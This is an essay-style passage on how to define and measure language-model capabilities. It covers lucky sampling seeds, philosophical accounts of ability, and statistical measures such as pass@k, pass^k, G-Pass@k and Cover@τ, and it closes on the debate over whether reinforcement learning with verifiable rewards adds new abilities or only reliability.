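For seven problems, the expected number of seeds that give all correct answers is 0.018, so there is probably no such seed. For a model that is right half the time, we should expect 16 seeds that give a perfect score on a test of 60 questions. But no seed is likely to raise either model's score much over thousands of questions, so the problem mainly affects narrow abilities, such as the ability to solve one specific problem.

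Perhaps the "trying" test rules out lucky seeds. It does for UNIFORM. With a fixed seed, UNIFORM produces the same output whatever we ask, so it fails the first half of the test.

The model in Epoch AI's ten-step example succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. We find a seed that gives a correct answer and then reword the question slightly. The rewording shifts the model's probabilities a little, so the same seed may lead to a different token early on, and everything after that may change. If the rewording amounts to a fresh draw, the new answer will almost certainly be wrong. The original correct answer then fails the second half of the test, so it doesn't count as an attempt and we have to discard it.

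This is the result we wanted, but we reached it by concluding that the model wasn't trying to solve the problem. It was trying, since it wrote out ten relevant steps. Most of its wrong answers would also change if we reworded the question, so we would have to discard those too and conclude that the model hardly ever tries. The test works well only when a model's answers are fairly stable.

Harding and Sharadin offer the test as one way of applying their definition, and they admit that it can fail. With very specific capabilities, for instance, any change to the input may be relevant. Under the definition itself, what counts as an attempt depends on the best explanation of the output, and by that standard the lucky solution is an attempt. But the attempt succeeds, so if the lucky seed is one of the background conditions, the model has the ability.

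We could adapt the test to random outputs by comparing many answers before and after each change. The distribution of answers should shift when the numbers in the question change and stay roughly the same when only the wording does. UNIFORM and the model that picks a random number from 50 to 60 both fail this version. The ten-step model passes, so its wrong answers count as failed attempts. The adapted test gives a better account of trying, but it doesn't solve the problem of the seed, because the lucky attempt still succeeds.

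The simplest solution is to keep the seed out of the background conditions and require success across seeds. Another part of the paper supports this. Harding and Sharadin consider a model trained so well that it would never try to produce hate speech. It seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. For such cases, they could borrow Mandelkern and colleagues' idea of a practically available action. They suggest that an action is available to a model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it, which they measure by adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that count as performing it. If the action is solving one particular problem, that sum is $p$. Their suggestion makes sense only if the seed is free to vary, because with the seed fixed, every such sum would be 0 or 1 and availability would not come in degrees.

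A lucky seed can still give a model a specific ability, in roughly the sense that Jaster was able to jump the fence that one time. The model succeeds if we hold everything fixed, including the seed, but that doesn't give it an ability it would keep for the next draw.

Removing the seed leaves other favourable conditions in place. A sampling procedure might draw 10,000 answers and return one that a checker accepts. With $p$ at one in a thousand and a perfect checker, it would return a correct answer about 99.995% of the time. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare a model and its surroundings to a glass in a protective box. We can measure how fragile the glass is, or how fragile the glass and box are together, but we have to say which. Here the model solves the problem reliably only in combination with the checker. Harding and Sharadin similarly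 would treat elaborate set-ups that link many calls to a model as new models.

### Do models have abilities at all?

So far we have assumed that the model could have abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word for agents, so a glass has a disposition to break but no abilities. The title of Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) suggests one reason to think language models have no abilities either. If they don't, theories about darts players and golfers may not apply to them.

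Harding and Sharadin call models "non-agents" for convenience, but they say their argument doesn't depend on the label. We use words like "able" for things that are clearly not agents, as when we say that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture. And if models turn out to be agents, an account based on theories of human ability should still apply to them. *Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024) avoids the issue by defining capabilities as dispositions whose realisation interests us. By that definition, a car that responds well on ice has a capability, and so does a rabbit whose lungs respond well when a wolf is chasing it.

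It is also unclear where agency begins. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung treats agency as a profile with several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system may score high on some of these and low on others. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire and concludes that, on almost all of them, language agents and related systems can have both.

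Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish agents' abilities from objects' dispositions by how they come about. Agents have to work at their abilities by practising and adjusting to feedback, whereas a vase is fragile without any effort. They argue that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, can have agents' abilities, but that systems based on logical rules have only the dispositions of objects.

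Whether models have abilities or only dispositions makes little difference to the reliability condition. A vase that broke once in a thousand hard knocks wouldn't count as fragile, so dispositions also raise the question of how often something has to happen. As with abilities, the answer varies. Kasirzadeh and McGeer point out that we may call a dog aggressive as a precaution even if it seldom attacks. And if Vetter and Jaster are right that an ability can require less reliability than the corresponding disposition, denying that models have abilities could make the standard stricter.

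### Thresholds and curves

Some later writers have adopted Harding and Sharadin's definition. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites it as a philosophical account of what a capability is. Other researchers have chosen definitions that lead to different conclusions about whether a model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem has the capability to solve it.

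*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) starts from a view close to the possibility account, that capability measures whether a model can generate a correct answer. To make this practical, the paper counts a question only if $p$ is above a small threshold, typically between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. Our model is at the bottom of that range. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a success probability below about 0.023 as effectively zero, so the same problem is out of the model's reach. The paper also counts a problem as feasible only if $p$ exceeds zero by a sufficient margin, to exclude "lucky guesses".

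*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates capability from reliability altogether. It describes a hypothetical model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. The model solves nine of the tasks at least once, but none on all four attempts. The paper says the model "can still do" all nine, though none reliably. On this usage, at least one success in four attempts would show that our model can solve its problem, and the chance of that is 0.4%.

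It is hard to see what could make any one of these thresholds correct. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, suggest a more cautious approach that treats performance as at best defeasible evidence of competence, which further evidence can overturn. They recommend testing models on new material under controlled conditions and studying the internal mechanisms that produce the answers. This approach fits Harding and Sharadin's first requirement, which they state in terms of the strength of the evidence, better than it fits their definition, which makes reliability part of what a capability is.

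Voudouris and colleagues treat capabilities as dispositions that come in degrees, and they don't use a single threshold. They propose measuring how the probability of success changes as a task becomes more demanding. In arithmetic, for example, we might vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. They call for repeated measurements because a model's outputs are random. The result is a curve, though they allow evaluators to summarise it with a single figure, such as the largest number of steps at which the model still has a high chance of success.

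Unlike a single success probability, such a curve can distinguish the ten-step model from a program that guesses a whole number from 0 to 999 when all the answers are in that range.

| Steps in the problem | Right half the time at each step | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Unlike the guesser's chance of success, the model's falls as problems get harder, as we would expect if it is really working on them. So when the model solves a ten-step problem, it is lucky, but the success comes from the same disposition that lets it solve easier problems more often.

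This approach requires a scale of difficulty that doesn't depend on how well the model does. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features of a mathematical problem make it hard for a language model. Open problems are especially difficult to place on such a scale, because nobody knows how many steps a solution will take until somebody has found one.

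## What do counts of correct samples measure?

Where nobody can say in advance how hard a problem is, a tester has little to go on except counts: how many samples she drew, and how many were correct. Suppose she draws 1,000 samples on one problem and one of them is correct. Her best single estimate of $p$ is 0.1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, or from one in 40,000 to one in 180. If $p$ were at the bottom of that range, 1,000 samples would contain a success only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the top, they would contain one success or none only 2.5% of the time:

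$$1-(1-p_{\text{low}})^{1000} = 0.025, \qquad (1-p_{\text{high}})^{1000} + 1000\,p_{\text{high}}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{999} = 0.025$$

If all $n$ samples fail, we can look for the largest $p$ that would still produce $n$ failures 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 failures, $p$ may therefore still be as high as 0.3%. That is three times the estimate for the model that succeeded once, so the model with no successes may be better.

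The approximation is rough for small $n$. Eight failures only put $p$ below 31%, so the model may get a few of the training questions that Le and colleagues class as too difficult right a quarter of the time. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that the usual estimate of the standard error is zero when every sample fails, which can be mistaken for certainty that $p$ is zero.

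When the tester stops also matters. Many people try a model on a problem until it works and then report how long it took. Suppose $p$ is one in a thousand, and each of many testers stops at the first success and estimates $p$ as one divided by the number of samples drawn. Their estimates will average about 0.7%, seven times too high, because the few who succeed almost at once pull the average up.

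### What would a guesser have scored?

Even an exact value of $p$ wouldn't tell us whether the model had worked the problem out. To compare that explanation with guessing, we can use a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{the model works on the problem})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{it guesses})}$$

After the test, we multiply the odds we had given the first explanation by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

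On a problem whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, Epoch AI's imaginary ten-step model and a uniform guesser each have about a 37% chance of giving exactly one correct answer in 1,000 samples. These chances are almost equal, so that one correct answer is practically no evidence that the model did anything but guess.

The same correct answer can be strong evidence against guessing if it comes on the first attempt and we now take the alternative to be that the model gets the problem right half the time.

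| What the tester learns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The only sample was correct | 500 |
| At least one of 1,000 samples was correct | 1.6 |
| Exactly one of 1,000 samples was correct | practically 0 |

In the second row, the tester has heard about the success but not the failures. In the third row, the failures rule out a model that is right half the time. So anyone who reports a success should also report the number of attempts, and preferably the number of other successes.

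Now suppose the output is a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker accepts it. Even a very short proof might take 50 tokens. UNIFORM, the program that ignores the question, produces any particular text of that length with probability $10^{-250}$. Even if there were $10^{100}$ different correct proofs of 50 tokens, UNIFORM's chance of finding one in 1,000 samples would be only about $10^{-147}$. If the ten-step model's steps together form a proof, its chance is 62%, so the likelihood ratio is greater than $10^{146}$.

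That rules out guessing but not luck, because the ten-step model still had to succeed at ten steps, each with an even chance of failure. The ratio also compares only two explanations, and there are others. The model may have seen the proof during training, or the checker may be faulty.

Real guessers are also better informed than UNIFORM, as Kenny was about "seize". *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a rubric for rating how easy a test is to guess, including through "semi-informed" guesses such as naming a commonly reported value. Under the rubric, the problem is minimal if guessing would succeed less than about 10% of the time. That limit is sensible for a single attempt, but a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts.

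Lucky successes are a bigger problem with multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 68% chance of at least one correct answer in four samples. *ProxyThinker* (2025) therefore removes every multiple-choice question from a mathematics test before counting successes over repeated samples, which leaves 114 problems.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) instead estimates how many correct answers were lucky. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right each time. Its accuracy is then

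$$a = K + (1-K)c, \quad\text{so}\quad K = \frac{a-c}{1-c},$$

which is the same correction that separated the batter from the speller. If there are four options and the model gets 62.5% right, it knows half of the answers, and a fifth of its correct answers are lucky guesses. The formula can't identify which ones they are. According to the paper, no signal computed from the model's own output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. (The formula also leaves out partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two options of the four.)

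Another approach is to ask each question many times in different forms. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, turned each five-option question into 26 versions by reordering the options, removing some, or adding "none of the above". On a medical test, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell by at least ten percentage points when only questions it got right in every version counted. Requiring a correct answer every time rules out repeated guessing, since somebody who guesses afresh among five options will be right ten times in a row about once in ten million attempts. But it doesn't rule out a single guess that the model keeps repeating. A model that arbitrarily favours one option and sticks to it in every version will be right every time on a fifth of the questions.

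So far we have assumed that the tester chose the problem before she saw the hit. Suppose instead that she tests a model on 500 problems, with 1,000 samples each, and that $p$ is one in 100,000 on every problem. She should expect about five hits, and her chance of getting at least one is over 99%. If she reports the problems with hits, their observed success rates will be at least 100 times $p$.

She can check by drawing another 1,000 samples on a problem that produced a hit. If $p$ is one in 100,000, the chance of a second hit is 1%, and if $p$ is one in 1,000, it is 63%. (With whole-number answers from 0 to 999, a guesser would be expected to get at least one hit on 316 of the 500 problems. With checked proofs, no realistic number of problems would make a guesser's success likely.)

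### At least one of k

Most published counts cover whole benchmarks. The best known is pass@k. If the samples are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is one minus that. Averaging over $T$ problems gives

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to draw $k$ samples per problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result varies a lot from one run to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that most researchers now use. They drew $n$ = 200 samples for each of 164 programming problems, counted the number $c$ that passed the tests, and estimated pass@k for values of $k$ up to 100.

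The reasoning is as follows. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ samples. In $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them, every chosen sample is a failure. So the share of choices with at least one success is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Each choice consists of $k$ independent samples, so it contains a success with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. The average over all the choices has the same expected value, even though the choices overlap, so the estimator is unbiased.

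Putting the observed success rate $c/n$ into the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate of pass@k that is too low on average. The calculation is like drawing from the $n$ samples with replacement, so the same failure can come up twice. With one success in 20 samples, it gives a pass@10 of 40%, while the unbiased estimate is 50%.

When there is exactly one success, the unbiased estimate is $k/n$. One hit in 1,000 samples gives a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@100 of 10% and a pass@1,000 of 100%. The last figure means only that there was a hit. Given the confidence interval for $p$, the true pass@1,000 on this problem could be anywhere from 2.5% to 99.6%. Le and colleagues also set $k$ equal to the number of samples, in their case eight. On a problem with a $p$ of 10%, eight samples will all fail about 43% of the time.

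Chen and colleagues found that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, had a pass@1 of 28.8% and solved 70.2% of problems when given 100 samples for each. They also found that the best temperature depends on $k$. For one small model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes the outputs more varied and pass@100 requires only one correct sample. So a tester who wants to count as many problems as possible as solvable will choose settings that make the model less likely to solve a typical problem on the first try.

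The estimator works only when $k$ is no larger than $n$. Predicting pass@$k$ for a larger $k$ requires assumptions about values of $p$ too small to have produced a correct sample. After 1,000 failures on a problem, the true pass@10,000 could be zero or almost 100%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) compares forecasts with the results of 10,000 actual samples per problem and finds that standard extrapolation methods predict poorly when samples are few.

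The variables in the formula are also easy to misuse. *Beyond Pass@k: Measuring Reliability and Security of Agentic Code Generation* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes code that sets $n$ to the number of unit tests run on a single program and $c$ to the number it passes. An agent whose one program passes four tests out of ten then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and an agent whose program passes two out of five gets 100%, although neither has solved its task. In a simulated benchmark, this mistake produced scores of 96% to 98% where the correct ones were between 0% and 12%. Jiang and colleagues call the corrected measure reliability@k. The name is unfortunate because the measure is still the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, so an agent that fails half the time has a reliability@5 of 97%.

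### All of k, or most of them

Some tasks, such as handling refund requests, require an agent to succeed every time. For such tasks, *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ samples are correct. On one problem it is $p^k$, and the same counting argument gives the unbiased estimate $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The paper associates pass@k with "discovery" and pass^k with "reliability and consistency". When $k$ is 1, both equal the average success probability.

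The two measures can differ widely for the same model. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had models attempt 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 10.93%. On about 78% of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Its average success rate was 51.70%.

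Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.50% and succeeded all 20 times on 47.53% of the tasks. If its chance of success had been 66.50% on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on about 0.03% of them. Its successes must therefore be concentrated on tasks that it almost never fails. The gap between the two models is 15 percentage points in average success rate but 37 points in pass^20.

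*CORE-Bench* (2024) reports a similar pattern for an older agent asked to reproduce the results of scientific papers, with a pass^1 of 22.22% and a pass^3 of 8.89%. The paper says it is hard to make agents consistently solve problems they are "capable" of solving, so it evidently doesn't treat consistency as a requirement for capability.

Guessing may account for much of a high score over several attempts. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a small model four times on each of 7,254 problems. It solved 97.0% of them at least once (pass@4) and 64.1% all four times (pass^4). They attribute the high pass@4 of their untrained models to most of the tasks offering a choice of answers.

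But pass^k is a harsh measure when $k$ is large. A model with a 95% chance on a task will succeed 20 times in a row only 36% of the time, and one with a 99% chance only 82% of the time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, therefore proposed G-Pass@k, which comes with a tolerance $\tau$. It is the chance that at least a share $\tau$ of the $k$ samples are correct. If $m$ is $\tau k$ rounded up to a whole number, then on one problem it equals

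$$\sum_{j=m}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

This is pass^k when $\tau$ = 1, and pass@k when $\tau$ is so small that one success is enough. Liu and colleagues estimate the general measure from $n$ samples by counting choices in the same way. By the argument above, their estimate is unbiased for any $n$ of at least $k$, although they present it as an approximation that improves as $n$ grows.

Chen and colleagues give three example problems that a Codex model solves with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten samples, the measures are as follows.

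| Success probability | pass@10 | G-Pass@10, $\tau$ = 0.5 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 0.17 | 84% | 1.7% | under 0.001% |
| 0.005 | 4.9% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Average | 63% | 34% | 12% |

Liu and colleagues found large drops of this kind in the models of the time. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, QwQ-32B-Preview had an 88.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts and an 11.7% chance of succeeding in all 16. DeepSeek R1 was much steadier on another set of problems, where it scored 83.6% with $\tau$ = 0.5 and 69.5% with $\tau$ = 1.

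### Choosing the threshold directly

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, drop $k$ altogether. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which the model's success probability is at least $\tau$:

$$G(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of problems with } p \text{ at least } \tau}{\text{number of problems}}$$

At a low threshold, Cover@τ counts the problems that a model solves at least occasionally, and at a high threshold, only those it solves dependably. Dragoi and colleagues call the first count breadth and the second depth.

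They illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem per sample. Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten samples, A's score rises to 99.9%, while B's stays at 50% however many samples we draw, so B never beats A on pass@k. On Cover@τ, A scores 100% up to a threshold of 0.5 and zero above it, while B scores 50% at every threshold above zero. A therefore leads by 50 percentage points at thresholds up to 0.5, and B leads by the same margin at higher thresholds.

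Dragoi and colleagues then prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. For a single problem, the derivative of $1-(1-\tau)^k$ is $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$, and so

$$1-(1-p)^k = \int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau.$$

The right side adds up the weights $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ over all the thresholds that the problem meets, which are those up to $p$. If we average over the problems, the left side becomes pass@k, and each threshold's weight is multiplied by the share of problems that meet it, which is $G(\tau)$:

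$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The weights $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ add up to 1. When $k$ is 1, they are the same at every threshold, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As $k$ grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. At $k$ = 10, about 65% of it is on thresholds below 0.1, and at $k$ = 100, about 63% is on thresholds below 0.01. In the limit, pass@k is the share of problems on which $p$ is above zero, so it tends to 100% if $p$ is above zero on every problem, however small the values are.

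We can also show this without calculus. Suppose each sample gets a random number between 0 and 1 and succeeds if that number is no higher than $p$. At least one of $k$ samples succeeds exactly when the smallest of their numbers is no higher than $p$. So pass@k is the average value of Cover@τ when τ is the smallest of $k$ random numbers. Using the largest instead gives pass^k, and using the $m$-th smallest gives the version of G-Pass@k that requires $m$ successes. All these measures are averages of the Cover@τ curve, with different weights on the thresholds.

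The limit matters because some researchers have treated pass@k at very large $k$ as a model's "reasoning boundary", the set of problems it can solve at all. Unless the sampling rule cuts off rare tokens, every model's boundary, including UNIFORM's, contains every problem with an answer short enough for the model to output.

Dragoi and colleagues give a real example from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. In one set of probability problems, the correct answers take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they started from, reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 samples per problem. A guesser who knew the 30 values would have a 97% chance of solving any given problem within 100 samples. Rare but genuine reasoning could also produce the model's score, so the score can't show whether the model was guessing.

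They next compared this base model with five versions they had trained using different reinforcement learning methods. The table gives averages over five kinds of OMEGA problem, chosen to differ from the training problems.

| Version | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.34% | 14.94% | 1.10% |
| GRPO | 17.86% | 22.66% | 11.98% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 17.02% | 20.94% | 11.94% |
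| PPO | 18.38% | 22.66% | 13.68% |
| GSPO | 18.00% | 20.26% | 15.36% |
| KL-Cov | 28.34% | 33.58% | 23.34% |

Of the problems that the base model solves at least 20% of the time, it solves only about 7% at least 80% of the time. For KL-Cov, a method meant to keep a model's outputs varied during training, the share is about 70%. The ranking of the trained versions also depends on the threshold, with GRPO joint second at 20% and fourth at 80%. In a second experiment, the models were trained on simple equations and polynomials, then tested on integration. GRPO came first at the 20% threshold, with 66.00% against 62.00% for KL-Cov, but at the 80% threshold KL-Cov led GRPO by 56.33% to 48.67%.

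Dragoi and colleagues summarise a model's whole curve in one number. They measure the area between it and another model's curve at the thresholds where it is higher, then average this area over all the other models. On OMEGA, KL-Cov scores 12.78 and the base model 0.19.

These results don't show what the base model can do at very low success probabilities, because a problem with a $p$ of one in a thousand counts as unsolved at both thresholds. On a harder version of the probability problems, the base model did much better than the trained ones when the number of samples was large. It did well at thresholds below 0.01, but its coverage had fallen sharply by 0.025. We could describe that as a wide range of weak abilities or as no ability at all, depending on the threshold we choose, and the curve doesn't determine which threshold is right.

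To exclude guesses, the threshold must be higher than the success rate of guessing. A uniform guesser on five-option questions has a $p$ of exactly 0.2, so it gets a perfect Cover@0.2. Cover@τ is also harder to estimate than pass@k. Dragoi and colleagues use the observed success rate on each problem, which can fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. With only eight samples, a problem with a $p$ of 0.15 has a 34% chance of counting as solved at $\tau$ = 0.2. No formula can completely remove this bias with a finite number of samples, but using many samples makes it small.

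Dragoi and colleagues say that pass@k summarises only part of the information in the Cover@τ curve. That is true of pass@k for any one $k$, but the scores for all values of $k$ together determine the whole curve. For instance,

$$\text{pass}^4 = 4\,\text{pass@}1 - 6\,\text{pass@}2 + 4\,\text{pass@}3 - \text{pass@}4.$$

Ganguly and colleagues report pass@1 to pass@4 for their small model as 0.856, 0.943, 0.963 and 0.970. The formula gives a pass^4 of 0.648, which agrees with their reported 0.641 to within rounding error. So a published pass@k curve contains information about reliability if it includes the small values of $k$.

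### When attempts aren't independent

All these calculations assume that every sample on a problem has the same chance of success and that no sample affects another. This assumption is safe when a program draws each answer from the same bare prompt with fresh random numbers. It is less safe for agents that act on external systems. If the first attempt at a refund changes the customer's record, the second attempt starts from a different record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that earlier attempts must leave the external state unchanged for later ones. Li and colleagues meet this condition by restoring the database before each attempt.

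Attempts can also share a hidden cause without affecting one another. Suppose an agent needs a website that is down on half of all days, and it always succeeds when the site is up, so its overall success rate is 50%. If its ten attempts were independent, it would have a 99.9% chance of at least one success and a 0.1% chance of ten. But if it makes all ten on the same day, both chances are 50%. Shared causes make pass@k lower and pass^k higher than they would be for independent attempts with the same average success rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models an agent's work as a chain of random steps, explicitly assumes independence for both measures and criticises benchmark reports for rarely checking the distributions behind their scores.

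For a claim that a model can solve problems of a certain kind, the number of problems tested usually matters more than the number of attempts at each. Milletarì and Kundu simulate a test with 20 problems and 20 attempts at each, with an average success rate of 48%. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points if they treat the 400 attempts as 400 separate problems, but 7.3 points if they account for there being only 20 problems. With more attempts, they would learn more about those 20 problems but hardly anything about others.

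### Accounts of ability behind the measures

Each measure resembles an account of ability, if we take the relevant situations to be the possible draws on a problem.

| Measure | When one problem counts fully | Closest account of ability |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k, as $k$ grows without limit | $p$ is above 0 | Possibility account: success in at least one relevant situation |
| pass^k, as $k$ grows without limit | $p$ is 1 | Brown's and Fusco's accounts: an available course of action that guarantees success |
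| Cover@τ | $p$ is at least $\tau$ | Jaster's success view: success in a large enough proportion of situations |
| pass@1 | Never, unless $p$ is 1; otherwise it counts as $p$ | Mandelkern's equation: the chance of being able to succeed on this occasion |

G-Pass@k lies between the first two rows and approaches Cover@τ as $k$ grows, except on problems where $p$ is exactly $\tau$.

Pass@k matches the possibility account only in the limit, as $k$ grows without bound. At any finite $k$, it measures how reliably $k$ samples include at least one correct answer, not how reliably a single sample is correct. A pass@8 of 90%, for example, means that eight samples are usually enough to get a correct answer.

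The comparison with Jaster's view is closer, but it raises her problem about the threshold again. Nothing in a benchmark determines whether $\tau$ should be 0.2 or 0.8, just as no single success rate fitted both the batter and the speller. Publishing the whole curve avoids choosing a threshold, but it doesn't give a yes-or-no answer about whether the model has the ability.

None of the measures corresponds to an account of ability that requires control or competence. They depend only on the values of $p$, so two models with the same $p$ on every problem get the same scores, even if one reasons and the other guesses. For example, flipping a fair coin to answer yes-or-no questions gives a Cover@0.5 of 100%, because $p$ is 0.5 on every question.

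## Do models gain abilities from reinforcement learning, or only reliability?

Developers commonly raise a model's success probability on mathematics and programming problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model answers each training problem several times, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training program then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, a common version, each answer's weight in this adjustment depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its group:

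$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, as they nearly always are when $p$ is one in a thousand, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Suppose training raises $p$ on a problem from one in a thousand to one in two. By most reliability standards, the model has gained an ability. On the possibility account, it could already solve the problem and now does so more often. Researchers have been arguing since 2025 about which description is right.

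### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME24). They also tested programming and questions about images. They drew up to 1,024 samples per problem at temperature 0.6, choosing each token from the most likely ones that together make up 95% of the probability, and mostly limited answers to 16,384 tokens.

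With one sample per problem, the trained models did better. But the base models' scores rose faster as $k$ grew, and they usually took the lead somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at $k$ = 128. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO training and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on:

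| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base models don't always catch up by $k$ = 256, even in this paper. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, versions of a base model trained with six different methods were all still slightly ahead of it.

Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model solved. On AIME24, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one 20, including one the starting model missed. They conclude that this training "does not introduce fundamentally new reasoning capabilities".

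### What the conclusion assumes

Yue and colleagues move from these counts to a claim about capabilities by treating a problem as within a model's "potential scope" if at least one of $k$ samples is correct. This rule is close to the possibility account. But on the pure version of that account, even UNIFORM can solve these problems, so training would add nothing.

Yue and colleagues make the same point about picking tokens at random, but reply that their base models succeed at $k$ = 128 or 1,024, which are practical numbers of samples. This reply is sensible, but it changes the test from whether success is possible to whether $p$ is above a low threshold. A model has an even chance of at least one success in 1,024 samples if $p$ is about one in 1,500, and in 128 samples if $p$ is about one in 185.

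The same experiments support a different conclusion if the threshold is higher. On Minerva, training made success rates near 100% more common for the 7-billion-parameter model and rates of 10% or 20% less common, but it also increased the number of problems the model never solved. The model therefore gained abilities if an ability requires an 80% success rate, but lost some if it requires only one success in 128 attempts. Dragoi and colleagues' Cover@τ curves depend on the threshold in the same way.

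The higher standard fits better with how we talk about people. If Susie practised until she hit the bullseye on half her throws, we would say she had gained an ability, even though she already hit it once in a thousand throws before practising.

Yue and colleagues also make a claim about reasoning that doesn't depend on where we set the threshold for ability. They say that the trained model's lines of reasoning were already among those the base model produced. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the text has $T$ tokens and the model gives the whole of it a probability of $P(y)$, then

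$$\text{perplexity} = P(y)^{-1/T}.$$

On two AIME24 problems, the trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the most predictable of its own answers. Yue and colleagues infer that the base model is highly likely to produce such answers.

But perplexity is an average over all the tokens, and a few of them may decide whether the answer is right. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains ten decisive ones, which the trained model always gets right and the base model gets right half the time. Those ten tokens raise the answer's perplexity under the base model by less than 1%, but the base model gets all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Low perplexity is therefore compatible with the kind of very low success rate that is in dispute.

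### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Some of the base models' rare successes might be guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems each model had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time, and read every chain of thought that had led to a correct answer. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct chain of thought on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally get right without writing out any reasoning. The base model had at least one correct chain on 5 of 6 problems, excluding a seventh that was unclear, and the trained model had one on 4 of 6.

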